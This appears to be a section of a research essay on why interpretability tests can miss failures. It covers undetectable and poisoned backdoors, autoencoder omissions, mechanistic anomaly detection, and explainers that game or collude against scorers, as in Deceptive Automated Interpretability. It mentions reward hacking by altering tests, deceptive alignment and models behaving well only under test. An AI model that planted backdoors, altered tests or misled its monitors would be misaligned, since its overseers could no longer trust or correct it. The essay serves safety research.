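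The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" can add a backdoor to any model. The altered network checks whether its input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and changes its answer if it does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who lacks the key and can only run the network, not look inside it, could not feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. A tester could run billions of trials, including carefully chosen ones, and see nothing wrong.

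Someone who inspects the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. The second construction avoids this by having the company run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting network from a clean one, even given all the weights and training data. This proof also rests on cryptographic assumptions, and it covers only two simple kinds of network, one based on random features and the other with a single hidden layer.

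For those networks, an efficient test cannot be both sound and complete for the claim "this network has no backdoor". Suppose an efficient explainer and an efficient test, using only the finished network, accepted the claim noticeably more often for clean networks than for backdoored ones. Together they could tell the two apart, which the proof rules out. A client could instead get evidence from the training process by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this is much harder when the company contributes expertise as well as computing power.

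Later researchers used obfuscation to extend the result to some language models. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), this requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits. The same paper presents backdoors that no algorithm can detect, whatever its computing power.

An attacker with less control over training faces stricter limits. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can plant a trigger rule only through the labels of training examples. The training procedure must learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. A rule too hard to learn cannot be planted this way. In experiments on four language models, the defender could recover a learnable secret rule more easily as the attack became more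 successful. When the rule was designed to be unlearnable, both the attack and the recovery did no better than chance.

However, the defender needs examples of triggers, and a random sample may contain none. Kaneko's result covers reconstructing the rule but not discovering that a backdoor exists.

### Parts the explanation never mentions

Even on inputs that the tester did try, an explanation can be true and still leave out something important. Sparse autoencoders provide a clear case, because they never rebuild the activations exactly:

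h = ĥ + e

The feature descriptions cover only the rebuilt part, ĥ. The network's later layers receive h, which includes the error e, so they can use information missing from the descriptions.

The training penalty forces the autoencoder to leave out some weak concepts. Suppose a concept has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and is present with strength a. If the autoencoder records it with strength z, this direction adds (a − z)² + λz to the training loss. The loss is lowest when z is a − λ/2, or 0 if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 0.4 is therefore left out, however much the later layers depend on it. Rare concepts are also more likely to be left out. Omitting a concept present with strength a on a fraction p of inputs adds at most p·a² to the average squared error, so an autoencoder with a limited number of features reduces its loss more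 by representing common ones.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) illustrates how much information can become hard to reach when a network's activations are converted into autoencoder features. A linear classifier trained on the original activations recognised classes of pictures with an F1 of about 0.998, while the best combinations of autoencoder features reached 0.897 with one autoencoder design and 0.752 with another. The classifier had more help from labelled examples, so the loss caused by the conversion may be smaller than the gap in scores.

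Other ways of simplifying activations can also lose information, and a summary that accounts for most of the variation can omit an entire ability. In an experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a small network had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which its activations varied most, the network could still identify the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. Accuracy on the hard feature improved only when they kept at least four directions.

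Some tests of circuits hide omissions because they leave in place connections that the explanation does not list, and these can add to the measured accuracy. If an explanation lists one connection from an attention head, a common procedure keeps all the connections from that head. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the listed connections.

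Listing what every part of a network does would not be enough either. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* considers the deliberately bad plan of checking a model for deception one neuron at a time. Every model would pass, because no single neuron can be deceptive. Deception would depend on how the neurons work together, and an accurate list of what each one does might not describe that.

Each gap can also make the other harder to detect. If a component is inactive on all the test inputs, removing it changes nothing on those inputs, so an explanation that leaves it out passes the test. The omission matters only if another input activates the component.

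### Whether interpretability can show that deception is absent

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, generalises from problems like these in his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argues that researchers who look inside a model and find no deception cannot be sure there is none. Their tools make errors and leave part of the model's activity unexplained, and a deceptive model might represent its plans in an unexpected way. Nanda does not expect tests of behaviour to be highly reliable either, because a capable model could behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. He recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

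A clean result is still evidence against deception if the method usually finds deception where it exists. Suppose that one model in ten is deceptive and that an audit detects 80% of deceptive models with no false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance that a model is deceptive falls from 10% to about 2%. If the audit detects only 20% of deceptive models, the chance falls to about 8%. But detection rates come from tests on models with planted behaviours, and a model that learned deception by itself might be harder to catch. Even a 2% risk is far from high reliability, so this point supports Nanda's recommendation more than it answers his argument.

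Compact proofs address the problem more directly because they assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. But they do not yet work for large models, and they would require a formal definition of deception, which nobody has.

ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, which would avoid the need to define deception. *Competing with sampling* suggests building a "catastrophe detector", for example from a group of AI systems that investigate each of the model's outputs and mark it as catastrophic or not. The rate of outputs marked catastrophic is well defined, but ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

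### Searching for inputs that break the explanation

A tester can look at the worst cases instead of the average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three published circuits. For each circuit, it paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted inputs, which supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. It then measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full network on all million pairs.

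For the circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John", the divergence averaged 5.2 and reached 14.6. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences but become active when the object is romantic. The second circuit completes descriptions of Python functions, and seven of its ten worst cases had the same corrupted input. In those seven, the circuit tended to predict "file", a word that appeared in the corrupted input but not in the real one. The third circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year, did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the network's.

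These failures turned up among ordinary inputs, without any optimised search. The "Mary and John" sentences included only eight different objects, so a wider choice of objects might reveal worse failures.

The largest divergence in a sample may not be the largest overall. With 59 independently sampled inputs, a tester can be 95% confident that the largest divergence they saw is at least as large as in 95% of all cases, but the divergence in the remaining 5% could be far larger.

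A search for counterexamples is most useful when it finds one, because a single counterexample disproves a claim that was supposed to hold for every input. Finding none is only as convincing as the search's ability to find failures that exist. For example, no feasible search would find a failure that occurs only on inputs containing a valid digital signature.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

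*Low-probability estimation* tries to calculate how often a rare output occurs, even if it has never appeared in a sample. ARC's main example is a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions are all true. Each is true for one input in a million, and analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one case. ARC calculates that estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. That estimate would be very rough, because a sample of a million inputs has a 37% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million condition. Using 100 million inputs per condition would reduce the typical error in each rate to about 10%, and would still require only a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸ inputs.

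The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. Suppose a hidden trigger makes all three true at once on one input in ten million. The probability of a catastrophe is then at least 10⁻⁷, a hundred billion times the estimate. But the trigger raises the rate of each condition by only about a tenth, which separate samples would hardly reveal. Showing independence therefore requires a sound analysis of the whole model, including the parts that a human explanation might omit.

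*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) tests two ways to estimate how often a small transformer produces a particular rare token. One, importance sampling, searches for inputs that lead to the token and then corrects for having favoured them. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's output scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolates it to rare values. Both were more accurate than plain random sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

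Importance sampling can fail badly when the search cannot find the relevant inputs, such as those that trigger a backdoor. Extrapolation does not need to find them, but it assumes that rare outputs arise in roughly the same way as common ones, and a backdoor could violate that assumption. Both approaches need a precise description of the input distribution, so neither gives an estimate for kinds of input missing from that description.

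### Checking the reason for each output

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* would check each input as it arrives, so nobody would have to anticipate every input in advance. Suppose a coding model usually passes a set of software tests by writing correct programs, but once passes by altering the tests. The score is the same, but the explanation for the model's usual success does not account for this one. A detector that picked up the difference could stop the output before anyone used it, even if nobody had thought of that way to cheat.

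ARC believes that a working version would solve deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to hide its real aims, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View*, by June 2026 nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Some of ARC's researchers remain optimistic, but the organisation has mostly put the problem aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

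Much of the difficulty is deciding when two outputs have the same reason. A model that writes a program in an unfamiliar language may use some different components without doing anything wrong. Comparing circuits directly would not show whether the reasons differ. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search on tokens of the same frequency, they found different connections each time, although the circuits did the same job. A detector that treated every such difference as an anomaly would constantly raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a billion ordinary outputs, someone would have to investigate 10 million.

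## Explainers that optimise against the test or try to mislead

Sampled tests can miss rare failures even when the explainer has no influence over the result. They become weaker still when someone chooses an explanation for its score, and this can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a person writes 100 descriptions of a feature, all worthless, so that a scorer using any of them might as well toss a coin. Each description faces 20 yes-or-no items. A worthless description gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

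1 − (1 − 0.0207)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 88%

If the person then publishes only the best description, readers see a score of at least 75% that came from luck.

Fresh items remove this advantage, because the winner again has only a 2% chance of getting 15 out of 20. The items stay fresh only while their scores don't influence what the explainer submits. If an explainer learns its exact score each time and can reword a description to change the scorer's answer to one item at a time, it can work out the right answers to all 20 items in 21 submissions.

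The tester should therefore count submissions and set the length of the test accordingly. If K worthless descriptions face n items, the chance that any of them scores 75% or more is at most K·e^(−n/8). Keeping that chance below 1% takes 74 items for 100 descriptions and 148 for a million. The bound holds only if the explainer writes every description before it learns any scores. Lan and colleagues also recommend testing on random or complete portions of the data and reporting the cases that fail.

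### Training on the score

Training repeats this selection many times, so the explainer can learn to produce anything the score rewards. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone. The model writes several candidate descriptions, and a second model writes texts to fit each one. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its texts. Over two rounds of training, the explainer learns to prefer high-scoring candidates to others that sound plausible but score lower.

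They compared the result with four other sets of descriptions, including ones by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two layers in each of three models. On all six layers, the trained explainer did best at a test close to its training score, which measures whether texts written from a description activate the feature. It also did best on five of the six at matching a feature's effect on the model's output, which training had not rewarded, so at least part of the improvement was not specific to one test. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, it scored 71.0% on this output test, against 63.3% for the best alternative.

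The training score counts only the most successful text, so a description that names five topics can score well if only one of them is right. One successful description names the Dart programming language, its core library, a particular file, the "Zone" class, "async" and "Future". A text that mentioned nearly all of these activated the feature at 135.5, above its listed maximum of 80.6. This result shows that something in the list activates the feature, but not which items belong in the description.

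In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), some trained explainers also scored higher on simulation than the descriptions they learned from, which averaged 43.3 out of 100.

The evidence on natural language autoencoders is mixed. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, ordinary training made plausible claims rarer, and training that began from untrue summaries raised their share only from 0.08% to 0.7%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got better results with a larger model on a test that training had not used. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description of its activations, along with related words, and converted the difference between the two descriptions into a change in the activations. When this change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings,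 but the edit worked only about half the time.

A rising training score is therefore weak evidence by itself. The tester should hold back new items for the test used in training, and at least one different kind of test.

### Vague descriptions

A vague description lets the explainer submit several explanations at once. "Related to time" could refer to dates, clock times, durations, the past tense or the word "time". Suppose all five readings are false, and each has an independent 5% chance of fitting the texts that activate the feature. If the tester chooses a reading only after seeing those texts, at least one will fit 23% of the time.

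A tester can detect a description that is far too broad by comparing how often it fits with how often the feature is active. If the description fits a share q of ordinary passages and the feature is active on a share a, then the description's precision, the share of fitting passages on which the feature is active, is at most a/q. For example, if "related to time" fits 20% of passages and the feature is active on 0.5%, the feature is inactive on at least 97.5% of the passages that the description fits. The tester can estimate both shares from random passages and doesn't need to find a rare counterexample.

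Before the test begins, someone has to decide what an explanation predicts. If the explainer decides, it can offer the explanation "recognises whether the user is honest" but have the test check only a narrower claim, such as "active on the word 'honestly'". If the narrow claim passes, the explainer can present the broad explanation as having passed.

A separate translator should therefore see the sentence without the activations and mark which passages it covers. Using two translators who work independently can also reveal vagueness. If they apply the sentence very differently, it is not ready for testing. The explainer may correct a misreading before the test but not after seeing the results. Zhang and colleagues set a similar rule for people who question a language model about a claim. The claim stays fixed, and answers that only clarify it do not count as evidence. Even with these rules,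 a true description may fail because a translator misunderstands it.

### An independent scorer

In most automatic tests, the scorer is also the translator, because it decides what the description covers in each passage. When the same model writes and scores the descriptions, as GPT-4 did in OpenAI's 2023 experiment, any unusual way it reads a phrase is likely to affect both steps, so a description can score well and still mislead a person.

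Model judges also have biases that an explainer could exploit. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that these judges favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. They would accept a model as a checker only if its chance of passing a false claim stays below a fixed limit, whatever strategy the other side uses.

In *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025) found that cooperating models could give harmful features harmless descriptions that scored well. The tester should therefore choose a scorer that comes from a different developer and has never been trained together with the explainer. The two models will still be only partly independent, because different developers train their models on much of the same text.

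### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Another approach is to include a hostile explainer in the test. Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues do this in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, where the classifier, Arthur, receives pieces of an input from a helper, Merlin, and a saboteur, Morgana, with no indication of which one sent each piece.

Suppose Arthur has to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and both kinds contain sea and sky equally often. Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code in which Merlin shows sea for a boat and sky for an island. Arthur would classify every picture correctly, but the pieces would reveal nothing about boats or islands. Morgana can break this code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur learns to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to show pieces that distinguish the classes.

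The theorem concerns the *precision* of Merlin's pieces. To calculate it, take a random picture and the piece that Merlin shows from it, find all the pictures that contain this piece, and record what share of them belong to the same class as the first. Precision is the average of this share. In a task with two classes,

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B)

Here ε_c is how often Arthur fails to classify correctly from Merlin's pieces, and ε_s is how often Morgana fools him, each measured on the class where the rate is higher. B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. If ε_c is 5%, ε_s is 2%, and κ, α and B are all 1, precision is at least 93%. For two equally common classes, Merlin's pieces then carry on average at least 0.63 of the 1 bit needed to identify the class.

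The two remaining quantities contain the main assumptions. One of them, α, compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on pictures where a suitable piece exists. If Morgana is much worse at searching than Merlin, a low ε_s may only mean that she missed the pieces that would have fooled Arthur.

κ measures how unevenly pieces can cluster in the two classes. Suppose one class has six pictures with a different fruit in each, and a seventh picture with six different fish. The other class has six pictures with one of those fish in each, and a seventh with all six fruits. Merlin can show a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second, which works for 12 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can fool Arthur only on the other two. But every individual fruit and fish occurs once in each class, so precision is only 50%. In this example κ is 6.

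With the error rates above and κ = 10, the guarantee falls from 93% to 78%. If α is also 0.1, the guarantee falls to 27%, which is useless for two equally common classes. Nobody can yet confirm that κ is small for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that even where such clusters exist, Merlin would find them hard to identify.

In one experiment, Arthur was trained on census data to accept only men, and Merlin was penalised for showing the column for sex. Merlin could show one column per person. Without Morgana's influence on the training, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of column revealed the person's sex. When the training required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin could no longer signal sex this way, and showed the column for sex if the penalty was moderate. With a heavy penalty, Merlin hid that column, Arthur's accuracy fell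 to 45%, and the discrimination ended.

The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the data because both are closely linked to sex. When they put these columns back, Merlin could use them instead. The method can guarantee that a piece is informative about the decision, but people still have to judge whether the information is acceptable.

They also compared the bound with the measured precision on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 2 and 4. The bound never exceeded the measured precision, and it was close for larger pieces but far too low for very small ones. This supports the assumptions about κ and α only for these digits.

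A similar test could measure how easily a scorer accepts false descriptions. One model would try to write true descriptions, and another, at least as capable, would earn a reward whenever the scorer accepted a false one. The tester would need features with planted meanings to know which descriptions were false. The measured error rate would be weak evidence of how often a stronger explainer could mislead the scorer.

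### Training a verifier to ask questions

Arthur judges a single piece, but a verifier can learn more by asking questions. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proposed training two networks together: a prover that argues for a particular answer whether or not it is right, and a verifier that tries to find the right answer. Letting the prover choose its strategy first leads to useless solutions.

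Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day extend this idea in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. They prove that, for problems that have a valid proof system, a prover and verifier form such a system exactly when they reach an approximate equilibrium of a particular game. In this game, the verifier commits to its strategy first, and both players' scores depend on the verifier's worst-case error rather than its average error. Training a prover and verifier to reach this equilibrium is much harder than defining it.

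Hammond and Adam-Day's main experiment used GPT-4o as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, and half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Questioning one or two provers raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. The version with two provers had the fewest cases where the verifier was wrong on all ten attempts, but some remained. The experiments also left out several training methods that the theory suggests. They warn that the method does not yet guarantee safety and that it involves training a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

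### Models that prove their answers

If people write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound, training against it becomes much safer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, demonstrate this with greatest common divisors. For 48 and 18, the model should answer 6 and add the numbers −1 and 3 as a proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 48 and 18, and that

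(−1)·48 + 3·18 = 6

Any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides the left-hand side, so no common divisor is larger than 6. If the model answers 3 instead, no proof can pass, because every whole-number combination of 48 and 18 is a multiple of 6.

They trained small transformers on pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
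| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for passing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

No wrong answer could have a valid proof, although many correct answers lacked one. Rewarding the model for passing the test could therefore only increase the number of proved answers. The model also could not gain by writing a hundred invalid proofs and submitting the best one.

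Later work has looked for similar guarantees where nobody can write the verifier by hand. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that a verifier can learn from correct examples alone and still never accept faulty reasoning. The method starts from a finite list of candidate verifiers that must include a perfect one, and discards any candidate that rejects a correct example. It then accepts new reasoning only if all the remaining candidates do. The perfect candidate is never discarded, so faulty reasoning always fails. However, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the length of the list, which would be 2¹⁰⁰ for verifiers with just 100 yes-or-no settings.

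Zhang and colleagues instead study human verifiers who make mistakes. They prove a limit on false acceptances that holds even if the model adapts its answers, provided that each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 50 requirements and violates one. A randomly chosen check finds the violation 2% of the time, so it takes 149 checks to find it with 95% probability, and checking all 50 requirements in turn would be quicker. Random checks work much better for matrix products, where each check exposes an error at least half the time. They would be slow to expose a proposed mechanism that is wrong only about rare swaps, as with the schedule.

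### From answers to mechanisms

These methods mostly certify individual answers. A valid proof that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 does not show whether the network used Euclid's algorithm or a memorised table. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes how to check the overall result of an untrusted learning algorithm, for certain classes of yes-or-no functions, but the check covers how well the learned function performs rather than how it works.

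In principle, an interactive proof could also cover a precise claim about a mechanism. Amit and colleagues note that such proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether a network and an algorithm agree on every input of a given length and after every permitted swap, because a computer could try the cases one by one, reusing the same memory. A verifier with little computing power could therefore check an untrusted prover's answer, but the prover might need an impractical amount of computing power.

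The proof would also establish only the agreement it states. For the small XOR network, all 159 perfect placements would have valid proofs, even though they include placements for two different algorithms.
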